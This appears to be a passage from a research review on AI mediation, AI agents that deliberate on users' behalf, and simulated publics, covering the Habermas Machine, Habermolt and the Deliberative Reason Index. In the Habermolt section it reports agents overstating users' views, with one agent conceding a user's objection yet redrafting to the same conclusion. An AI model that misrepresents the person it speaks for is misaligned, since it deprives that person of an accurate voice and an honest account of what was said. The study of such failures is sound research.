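Some critics would object even if everyone understood the machine's statements. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the tool's design. Participants write opinions and judge drafts, but they never answer one another. The machine always has to produce a statement, so a discussion can't end with people realising that their positions are irreconcilable.

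He argues that this misreads Habermas, after whom the machine is named. For Habermas, a real argument requires people to be open to agreement, but it doesn't fail if they still disagree at the end. Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and holds that any outcome must stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so decided that consensus was the goal before anyone took part.

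Palomo Hernández's strongest point is that participants don't talk to each other directly. In the Habermas Machine, a neighbour can criticise the group statement, but he can't question the resident who wrote that Mill Road will flood. Brandom's account of reason-giving requires her to defend that claim, but the machine may drop or soften it without her ever having to do so.

Some of his other objections are weaker. He says that fairness in the system means maximising the group's total satisfaction, but he takes this from an earlier version. The 2024 system counts rankings instead of adding up predicted satisfaction. He also criticises the researchers for letting an LLM generate the questions and then filtering them, but accepts that a group could use the tool on its own questions. He acknowledges that his analysis covers the published design, not how people behave when they use it.

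According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, he and his co-author Oleart also argue more broadly that looking to technology to fix democracy reinforces depoliticisation (treating a conflict as a technical problem) and disintermediation (cutting out the organisations that connect citizens to politics). For example, a tenants' union can bargain with the council, organise a protest and campaign against councillors at the next election, but five renters cannot do any of this by typing their opinions into a machine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly warns that deliberative approaches tend to ignore how organised factions compete for power.

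This objection also applies to citizens' assemblies run by people, which bring residents together as individuals. AI makes the problem worse if it also removes the conversation, or if the council uses an easily produced statement as an excuse to stop meeting the union. But a council could use an AI mediator to learn what residents think and still negotiate with the organisations that represent them.

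### The designers' reply

Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept several of these concerns but argue that AI mediation could still ease Fishkin's trilemma between equality, participation and deliberation.

Tessler and colleagues argue that the process treats people equally because the simulated election gives everyone's predicted ballot the same weight, and designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more. But equal weight is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate, and the model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions so they can correct them. That would also make it harder to mistake the model's choices for an objective calculation.

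On participation, they argue that no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions, while LLMs can process far more text than they could a few years ago. However, they warn that enlarging the groups and optimising for approval might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They say the statements were informative in small groups but may not be in larger, more diverse ones. The designers therefore see vague wording as a real risk, greatest at the scale that makes AI mediation attractive. Low and colleagues add that a faster mediator doesn't save participants time, since they must still read and write, which is the burden that AI representatives are meant to lift.

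The reply is least complete on deliberation. The original design deliberately left out the quality of information, so if residents start with a false flood estimate, the machine may repeat it. Tessler and colleagues propose adding expert evidence, or one-to-one help from an AI assistant or coach beforehand. They concede that a machine that keeps people apart may fail to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, but participants may speak more honestly when nobody is watching them. They say research should determine whether a good proposal needs those personal ties.

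They also define common ground more broadly than their critics do. It can consist of claims that people accept for the sake of discussion without fully believing them, or of a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could amount to a meta-consensus. They add that the machine's statements should be proposals for people to debate, not binding policies.

AI mediation need not hide conflict, since a mediator could describe a disagreement precisely. Pol.is, an older platform, already does something similar. Low and colleagues explain that it groups people by how they vote on each other's statements and shows where they differ. But the published experiments tested a mediator that selects statements for approval. If the ecologist thinks an accurate account of the dispute makes her side look weak, she may prefer a blander one.

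The machine relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely. If a real decision depended on the result, a resident who learned how the machine works might exaggerate her view to pull the statement towards it. Tessler and colleagues say this needs more research, and they don't know whether people would take part in good faith when the stakes are real.

### Would people take part?

People who tried the Habermas Machine mostly liked it, but they had already agreed to take part in a study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked a representative sample of 1,850 adults in Germany how they would feel about joining an AI-run discussion. Each person read about six tasks in organising a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers described three tasks, chosen at random, as the work of AI and the other three as the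 work of people.

Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale where the average answer was 3.95 (about 0.15 standard deviations). They also expected lower quality, by 0.29 points against an average of 4.16 (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both differences are small, but they could matter to organisers who already struggle to recruit participants.

Among the individual tasks, people particularly disliked AI for processing information and arguments, including summarising, structuring arguments and combining opinions. The Habermas Machine does something close to this. People rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same, even though Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider fact-checking harder for AI.

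The penalty also varied with people's attitudes to AI. Those who saw large benefits or few risks in it responded to AI-run and human-run discussions in much the same way, while sceptics were less interested in the AI version. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide. It doesn't follow the familiar divisions of education or income, so an organiser who balances a group on those characteristics could still end up with too few people who distrust AI.

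The experiment measured reactions to descriptions, not participation. People might come to like an AI mediator after using one, which could explain why participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were more positive. The survey also dates from February 2025, and attitudes may have changed since. But most residents who receive an invitation won't have tried an AI mediator, so their first impression will affect who comes.

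A mediator that weighs every participant's opinion equally can't correct for people who stay at home. To measure whether using an AI mediator affects who attends, a town could send half its invitations for a discussion with an AI mediator and half for one with a human mediator, then compare who turns up.

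## What is lost when an AI agent deliberates in a person's place?

If a resident who works nights sends an AI agent to a council debate about a forest, the council hears a view it would otherwise have missed. But she doesn't hear her neighbours' objections, and she may never learn what the agent said for her.

The most direct evidence comes from Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built. By the time they described it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 debates, and agents had submitted 2,404 opinions.

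### How Habermolt works

An agent on Habermolt builds a memory of its user by interviewing her. On a schedule she sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those where the model judges that this memory holds enough to represent her. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from the memory. If she sends it to a particular debate, it first interviews her about the topic.

The agents also produce a group statement. Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement, and each ranks the proposals. A voting rule picks the winner by comparing the proposals in pairs. Debates have no rounds, so the platform recalculates the winner whenever someone adds a proposal or edits an opinion.

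A user can correct an opinion herself or tell her agent to rewrite it. Once a week, the platform emails her the recent action that another LLM rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

### What the agents say for their users

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, using a score that equals 1 when two texts are identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost every agent had a substantial memory of its user.

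Similar opinions aren't necessarily inaccurate, since people who sign up for such a platform may agree with each other. But 36 people are very unlikely to have chosen the same four opening words. Agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so one model's habits don't seem to be the cause. A longer memory didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who make time for one may have more distinctive views.

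An agent may fill gaps in what it knows about its user with the AI's default answer. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model this in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. In their model, the position an agent expresses is on average λθ + (1 − λ)μ, where θ is the user's real position, μ is the AI's default, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the user tells the agent more. If a resident wants none of the forest cleared, the default is to clear 40%, and λ is 0.25, her agent will on average argue for clearing 30%.

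Chen and colleagues model a group decision as the average of what people's agents say, and assume that telling an agent more takes effort. In this theoretical model, two people on opposite sides of the default tell their agents more, because each wants to offset the other, while two people on the same side tell their agents less, because each can rely on the other's effort. If larger groups behaved this way, a council might hear only a weak version of a view that many dog walkers hold strongly. The researchers did not test the result on real users.

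More information about a person helps only if it bears on the decision. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an LLM interview 46 adults about themselves for about an hour. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas. A model that had read the full interviews scored 40.0% at predicting their answers. The same model scored 39.2% with no information about the person, and guessing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%.

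The interviews did help the model guess people's personality types. But an LLM auditor found nothing in the transcript to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives for 85% of the model's wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions. Su and colleagues note that agents built from two-hour interviews have predicted survey answers well. The difficulty may therefore lie in choices between competing values, which are common in politics. The study didn't involve deliberation, but it counts against letting an agent infer a resident's view on the forest from a general chat about her life.

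Interviewing her about the forest should help, though the questions can influence her answers. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

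### Why so few users correct their agents

Low and colleagues designed Habermolt so that users could fix such errors, but few did. Of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight ever revised one. Each agent also submitted only one ranking per debate, so it seems nobody corrected the rankings, which decide the winner. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts such systems with voting, where people decide for themselves how to express their preferences as a vote.

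Users made few corrections, and Low and colleagues looked at 12 cases in which they told their agents what was wrong. Some wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" infrastructure instead of "essential". Others wanted the agent to add a consideration it had left out, and one asked for simpler language. Habermolt instructs agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however", which may have caused some of the overstatement.

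Complaining didn't always work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent's new draft conceded the point but reached the same conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. About half of the complaints followed an email that pointed users to risky opinions, so these cases can't show how common such errors are.

Users may leave their agents' opinions unchanged because they are satisfied with them. In the experiment on AI safety budgets by Anthis and colleagues, participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But people can also accept a view that isn't theirs. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed Swedish voters shortly before an election, then used sleight of hand to swap some of their answers for opposing ones. Asked to justify the altered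 answers, the voters corrected only 22% of them, and many argued coherently for positions they had rejected minutes earlier.

Those voters thought they were looking at their own answers, whereas a Habermolt user knows that an AI wrote hers and may be more suspicious. The Swedish result also has limits, since voting intentions didn't change when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried a similar method in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants in Argentina were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Asking Habermolt users how confident they are in each opinion might therefore reveal errors that they leave uncorrected.

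When users don't correct their agents, neglect is at least as plausible a reason as satisfaction. Low and Duys write that nobody bothers to check an agent if the debate won't change anything. The interface also discourages corrections, because correcting the agent's memory affects only what it writes in future. The user has to find and fix each earlier opinion herself, which takes more work the more debates her agent has joined.

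To separate these explanations, the platform could record whether users open the emails and read the opinions. Researchers could also ask users to pick their own agent's opinion out of several on the same topic. If users could do this and said the opinion was right, their silence would probably reflect satisfaction. If most never opened the page, neglect would be the better explanation. To test the interface, the platform could give half its users a "not my view" button beside each opinion and see whether corrections rose. Without such data, a low correction rate is no evidence that the agents are accurate.

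### Predicting a view and changing one

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines faithful representation by its results. An agent is faithful if putting it in the person's place leads, on average, to outcomes that are as good, by the participants' own preferences, as if the person had taken part, even if the agent doesn't say what the person would have said.

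Researchers tested the idea of an AI agent deliberating in a person's place by using records from the Habermas Machine experiments to train models to write participants' critiques for them. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique made the same point.

Even when critiques from trained models replaced every critique in a group, the final statements scored about as well as the originals. But the scores came from a model that predicts approval, not from the participants. Jarrett and colleagues also observed that the AI mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. This is a weakness in defining faithfulness by outcomes, because if a procedure ignores someone, any agent counts as representing her faithfully, whatever it says.

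The definition also leaves out what happens to the person. If the resident favours clearing the forest but would have changed her mind after hearing the ecologist, a perfect agent would change its position too, and the group would reach the same decision as if she had been there. But she would still want the forest cleared. She wouldn't know why her agent had changed its position, and she couldn't defend the result to a neighbour. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for testing decision procedures, not for replacing people who have to answer for decisions.

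Current models also seem poor at predicting how people change their minds. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters deliberated about issues such as immigration and health care. The researchers gave five models the voters' demographic details and had the models answer survey questions as those voters, before and after balanced briefings.

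The real voters became less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models' voters became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, GPT-5.1's voters became 0.75 points less hostile, so their shifts may have had little to do with weighing arguments.

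The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real voters also talked to each other while the simulated ones only read. An agent that had interviewed its user might do better than one that knew only her age, party and other demographic details. Still, an agent's ability to predict someone's present opinion is weak evidence that it can predict what she would think after a discussion.

People may learn something from an agent's discussion if they follow it. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets only slightly less when an agent spoke for them (an average of 13.9 percentage points) than when they took part directly (15.4). This suggests that delegation need not prevent people from reconsidering, although some of the change in both cases may just reflect people giving slightly different numbers the second time. Participants also rated their satisfaction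 during the process, so they were present, unlike a Habermolt user who is asleep while their agent deliberates.

We can't yet tell from Habermolt whether its users learn anything. Low and colleagues point out that the platform doesn't record whether users edit an opinion because the agent got it wrong or because they have changed their minds. Even if it did, they might have changed their minds because of something they read elsewhere.

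### How an elected representative differs

People already let politicians deliberate for them, so delegation can't be objectionable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, from trustees, who use their own judgement. Burke made the classic case for trustees in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He told his voters that a representative owed them his judgement, and objected to binding instructions because under them "the determination precedes the discussion".

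A Habermolt agent is mostly a delegate, since it states the view in its memory. Burke's objection therefore applies to it, because the user has settled her position before anyone has argued with her. An agent with more freedom to change position would avoid this problem, but the user would then rely on the model's judgement about her values.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes AI proxies as delegates for people who own shares through investment funds, but suggests that later versions could predict how an investor would vote with more time and knowledge. Those predictions would be hard to check, because the investor never does the thinking that the proxy is supposed to predict.

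In some respects, a user authorises her agent more fully than a voter authorises a politician. She chooses it herself and can dismiss it at any time, while a politician also represents people who voted for someone else. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) compares using such an agent to hiring a lawyer. But a lawyer normally asks the client before accepting a settlement, whereas a Habermolt agent can join a debate its user has never heard of and rank compromises for her. Low and Duys accept that predicting what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for her.

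An AI agent is less accountable to its user than a politician is to voters. Voters can remove a politician, who usually wants to keep the job, whereas an agent loses nothing if its user deletes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that choosing representatives who already want the right things can work better than threatening to punish them. A well-designed agent might be such a representative, but its user would need evidence of this before trusting it.

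The larger difference between a politician and an AI agent may be how many people can notice a misstatement. A politician who misstates what the town wants can expect complaints from residents, journalists and rivals. When an agent misstates a user's view, usually only that user can tell, and most users on Habermolt never corrected anything. If many agents run on the same model, they may also all make the same mistake at once without their users noticing.

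Elected representatives can also explain their decisions to constituents and hear their objections. The National Civic League's *The New Town Hall* describes an experiment that began in 2006, in which thirteen members of Congress held more than twenty online discussions with constituents about immigration and the treatment of terrorist detainees. The researchers invited some constituents at random. *Field Experiment Evidence of Substantive, Attributional, and Behavioral Persuasion* (Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues, 2015) reports that such meetings changed constituents' views on policy, their trust in the member and how they intended to vote.

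This was real political discussion, but people can be persuaded without learning anything, and most voters never attend such a meeting. A resident whose agent sent her a good account of the other side's arguments might learn more than she does from her councillor. The agent would have to report what it heard as well as what it said, and she would have to read the report.

### The case for sending an agent

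The best argument for delegation is that people can't attend most of the discussions that affect them. Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase. They want agents to speak where bringing people together would cost too much, not to replace people who already take part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also argues that agents could greatly widen representation in public decisions, but cautions against replacing human participation entirely.

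Giving people a vote isn't always enough to involve them. When the asset manager Vanguard let some investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible opted in, according to Fulay and colleagues. Most investors lack the time to study hundreds of proposals, so an AI proxy that only roughly represents their views might be better than a fund manager who votes without knowing what they want. But Fulay and colleagues warn that such a proxy could also make investors pay even less attention and, in the long run, leave them less able to understand the decisions.

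Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues also saw some value in agents. They rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an agent spoke for them, compared with 7.6 when they spoke for themselves and 6.1 with the single AI. When asked to compare an agent with a discussion among people, which the study didn't include, they split evenly. Some felt well represented, but one complained of having "no agency in the discussion" and another that the agent had been "steamrolled".

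That last complaint points to a problem with inclusion. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people and found that agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. Giving every resident an agent therefore wouldn't give them equal influence. Those who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might have an advantage, much as confident speakers do at a public meeting.

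A survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input on AI, suggests that people would rather have AI help them than replace them. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

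The participants came from an online recruitment service, and two-thirds were under 35, so these figures don't describe the world's population. They also measure what people say they want, which can differ from what they would do when short of time. People who reject an agent in a survey may still accept one if the alternative is having no say. The reluctance to delegate isn't specific to AI, since only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them.

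People also stay away for reasons other than lack of time. Nearly half of the participants said a main obstacle was that their view wouldn't change anything, and an agent can't fix that if the council ignores it. Information might do more to bring people in, since 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household.

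## Can a simulated deliberation replace a real one?

An AI representative speaks for a particular person, who can at least correct it. In a simulated deliberation, AI agents play all the citizens and no person takes part.

Rountree and Gastil (2026) argue that such simulations can help people deliberate. In one test, they had GPT-4o invent a parent, a school counsellor, a student and several others, then write their discussion of mental health in schools. The characters raised different concerns, including whether parents should always know what a child tells a counsellor. A trainee facilitator could join a discussion like this, see how the characters react, and try again with the same group. A health official facing a new virus could generate a debate about quarantine within minutes and send it to the affected communities for comment.

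Rountree and Gastil suggest that local governments short of money could run a simulation instead of an advisory citizens' assembly. They don't want AI to make the decision, and they reject simulation as a full substitute for talking to the people a decision affects. A town with no budget might otherwise hold no deliberation at all, but their suggestion is still one way an aid to deliberation could become a replacement for it.

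Wali and Tayyab describe the stronger version to warn against it. In their example, a government agency considering a new tax has an LLM play 10,000 people with different backgrounds instead of paying for citizen panels. The agency shows these simulated people balanced arguments and measures how their opinions shift. These AI agents form a synthetic public, which stands in for a real population. If this method worked, the council could learn what its residents would think about the forest after hearing the evidence, without inviting any of them.

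### When polite talk passes for reasoning

Suppose the council reads the transcript of a simulated debate that looks like good deliberation. The agent playing the renter thanks the ecologist for her flood estimate, explains why the town needs cheaper homes, and expresses hope for a plan that serves everyone.

The best-known way to score such talk is the Discourse Quality Index, which rates whether speakers justify their positions, show respect and engage with opposing views. But as Niemeyer and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure whether participants weigh the relevant considerations. The renter could praise the flood estimate and then ignore it when she ranks the plans. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), research on human groups has also found that respectful, well-run discussions can fail to improve people's reasoning.

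The problem is worse with AI, because an LLM can produce polite, well-justified text for any side of any subject. Flechtner borrows the term "facsimile problem" from research on moral reasoning, where it refers to models that imitate reasoning without understanding.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tone of a debate reveals little about whether the participants are responding to each other. The researchers had groups of six LLM agents debate Korean policy questions for three rounds. They then ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. Two other LLMs scored the texts, and the monologues did at least as well as the debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good.

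Jang and colleagues also compared debates where some agents changed sides with debates where none did. The groups where none did scored higher on respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2) and on responding to each other (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1). People can listen carefully and still keep their view, so these groups haven't necessarily failed. But a council that read only the transcripts could easily conclude, mistakenly, that agents had influenced each other most in the debates where nobody changed sides.

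### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures a pattern in what people think rather than how they talk. Participants privately complete the same survey before and after the discussion. They rate about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a short list of options. In the forest example, one consideration might be "Flooding on Mill Road would get worse", and one option might be to build on the rail yard.

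Researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their rankings of the options. Each correlation runs from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. If the group shares an understanding of the issue, any two people should agree about as much on the options as they do on the considerations.

*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* describes the usual way to picture this. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) plots each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on options along the other. A pair on the diagonal is perfectly consistent. Flechtner gives the formula for the whole group as

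DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × (sum of the absolute differences between the two correlations).

Suppose the renter, the dog walker and the ecologist rate the considerations and rank five options for the forest.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter and dog walker | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dog walker and ecologist | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
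| Renter and ecologist | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.8. Multiplying by two-thirds gives 0.53, so the DRI is about 0.47. The renter and the ecologist disagree on most things, yet they are as consistent as the dog walker and the ecologist, who agree on most things. The DRI can therefore measure meta-consensus without scoring a group higher for consensus. The least consistent pair is the renter and the dog walker, whose rankings are further apart than their concerns. If they noticed that the rail yard would suit them both and their agreement on options rose to 0.1, with the other differences unchanged, the DRI would rise to 0.73.

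This formula can give scores below the range of −1 to 1 that Flechtner states. Two people with identical ratings and exactly opposite rankings differ by 2, which gives a score of −3. Leaving out the doubling would restore the stated range but fit the original index less well, because Niemeyer and colleagues report that random answers score close to 0. With 30 considerations and five options, random answers would produce an average difference of roughly 0.43, which gives a score of about 0.15 with the doubling and 0.57 without it. The mistake is therefore probably in the stated minimum, not the formula.

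This hardly affects results from real groups, since Niemeyer and colleagues say scores usually fall between 0 and 1. They define consistency by a pair's shortest distance from the diagonal, which is the same difference divided by √2, as *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) sets out. A bigger practical problem is that researchers use more than one version of the index. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's *deliberr* (2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, so readers should check which one a study used before comparing its scores with those of another study.

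In one of the clearest examples from Niemeyer and colleagues' research, twelve members of a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, considered whether to upgrade, maintain or close a road through the Daintree rainforest. Beforehand, they agreed on many considerations but not on what to do, and their DRI was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign. After the jury deliberated, their DRI was 0.49.

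A higher DRI isn't always a better outcome, though. In another forum, on climate change, the most committed sceptics left once they realised their views wouldn't prevail, and the DRI then improved. The index measures how consistently the participants reason, so it can't show whether the right people are taking part.

### AI agents in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner used the DRI to test whether groups of AI agents reason together. Five agents completed the survey, discussed a topic for two rounds and completed the survey again. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, so Flechtner could compare the agents with 407 people who had answered the same questions. Flechtner ran each topic with 11 model configurations and three sets of instructions, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. One set of instructions told agents to deliberate. Another spelled out norms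 such as giving reasons, considering others' perspectives and not rushing to consensus. Under the third, agents skipped the discussion and took the survey twice, to show how much their answers changed without it.

| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of views at the start | about 6.5 | 18.8 |

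The discourse scores come from software that rates transcripts, and the human comparison is a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The difference between the AI and human scores is too small to matter much in practice. The other figures for AI groups come from runs with the detailed instructions. Diversity is measured as the average distance between two participants' survey answers. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports the same 1,980 runs, so it shouldn't count as a second study.

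The agents' DRI rose about 30% as much as the humans' did. Their gain was largest on a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia (about 0.24), and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that AI deliberation works better on practical questions than on contested ones about values, where people most need it. That is plausible, but the results for individual topics were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

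Even the overall comparison is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the plausible range for the human gain (0.026 to 0.196) starts slightly below the AI average. The AI groups may also have had less room to improve. Five agents with identical answers would score a perfect 1 on the DRI before the discussion, because every pair would agree completely on both considerations and options. A small gain could therefore mean either that the agents failed to reason together or that they started out so similar that they didn't need to.

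The transcripts support the second explanation. Agents acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policy proposals together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. Real assembly members started far apart and moved 1.21 points closer on the diversity measure, while the agents started close together and moved 0.26 to 0.37 points apart.

Some of this similarity comes from the experiment's design. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner had turned off the random variation in their answers, so they could be expected to disagree less than randomly selected citizens. Groups that mixed models from different companies are a fairer test, but their starting diversity was still only about 9.5, half the human level.

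### Giving the agents different views

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own point of view. Flechtner tried this in a pilot with 60 deliberations on three topics. He sorted the real participants' answers into five clusters per topic, had an LLM turn each cluster into a description of someone's values, and gave each agent one description.

This raised starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI fell by 0.058, which was not statistically significant. Agents' agreement on considerations rose almost as much as people's does, but their agreement on options didn't change. In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement on options had grown more. Flechtner interprets this as a reversal of human reasoning, in which agents adjust their values to fit the policies they prefer.

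The evidence for that interpretation is weak. If the agents had adjusted their values to match their preferred policies, the two should have become more consistent and the DRI should have risen. Each agent also had instructions to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, so it isn't surprising that their preferences barely moved, and this stability doesn't show whether the other agents' arguments were convincing.

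The pilot also exaggerated disagreement. On one topic, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 of the 29 participants, but each cluster got one agent, so three of the five agents represented the views of just five people. The pilot shows that it is easy to make agents differ from each other, but it doesn't rule out that they could learn from their differences under better instructions.

Flechtner also cites a study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the DRI survey to 54 LLMs and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had deliberated in 24 forums. They measured how well each model's way of connecting considerations with options matched the human group's. On average the models scored 0.18 and the people 0.34, with people scoring higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

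The results for individual models are more favourable to AI. People consistently outperformed 23 of the 54 models, but the other 31 were on a par with the human average, so the study is mixed evidence for Flechtner's claim that LLMs fall short. The models had also answered without hearing the discussion, while the people had just spent days in it. A low score may therefore mean that a model connects flooding and housing differently from the residents, but not badly. That difference is still a failure for a synthetic public, which is meant to show how these particular residents would reason.

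### Testing a simulation against a real poll

A council that wants to use a synthetic public needs to know whether it would reach the same conclusions as real people. Jang and colleagues argue that it would only if the agents' opinions are distributed across the population as people's are and the agents respond to what others say. Agents can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

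They tested the first requirement with 640 fictional Koreans and eight questions from national surveys. Their main model, GPT-6-sol, gave answers that were off by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. When the real survey showed one group supporting a policy more than another, the model got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties. A council using such a simulation to find out whether older or younger residents are keener to keep the forest would do about as well by guessing.

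The agents were also too similar to each other. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two agents matched in the same way. Giving each agent a full life story helped no more than giving it those four characteristics.

Jang and colleagues tested the second requirement by comparing the debates with the sealed monologues. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides during a debate, but this is weak evidence of persuasion because, in five of the six models, groups ended up with nearly the same average split when the agents couldn't see each other's arguments. A one-line reminder of an agent's original position also made the agent far less likely to change it, so the amount of apparent persuasion depended heavily on a detail of the instructions.

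People can also change their minds by thinking alone, so a similar result in humans wouldn't be absurd. But the result in agents means that their changes of mind don't prove they listened to each other.

The most direct test used a real deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues used each of six models to build 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

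The simulated publics failed at every stage. Before the agents read anything, between 29% and 89% of those who took a side favoured resuming construction, depending on the model. After the debates, this range narrowed to between 31% and 49%, so all six simulated publics would have stopped construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. Agents that wrote monologues in isolation produced results within nine percentage points of the debates.

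A further experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that the debates added so little because the agents follow their own previous text much more than what other participants say. The experiment showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the label on the argument's source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the label named another participant than when the argument had no source. When the label said that the agent itself had made the argument earlier, 81% to 93% changed sides.

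The comparison with the panel is limited because the real session included experts, moderators and time for questions, while the agents had short summaries and three rounds of debate. The percentages also leave out undecided people, and individuals may have switched in opposite directions without changing the totals. But none of the simulations came close to the real panel's split, even though it hardly changed after the first survey and a simulation could have come close just by starting near it and staying there.

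Wali and Tayyab compared simulated American voters with real ones and found errors that could also mislead officials. An official who relied on GPT-5.1 might cancel a real deliberation for fear that it would make people more hostile to the other party, and one who relied on DeepSeek V3 would conclude that deliberation has no effect.

### Will newer models do better?

Flechtner tested models from five families: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. All date from late 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones, including the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5. His results describe these older systems, which had no special training for deliberation.

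Jang and colleagues' more recent tests included GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the newer models still failed. But the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they used Claude Opus 5.5 only to score debates. In the study of 54 LLMs, models with extended reasoning did no better as a group than those without it, though that study is older still.

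Simulations should improve somewhat, because developers could train a model on records of real deliberations or build agents from interviews about the issue. Greater general ability may not be enough, though. A model can become much better at mathematics because a computer can check its answers, but nobody can check a prediction of what residents would have decided about a forest after three days of discussion.

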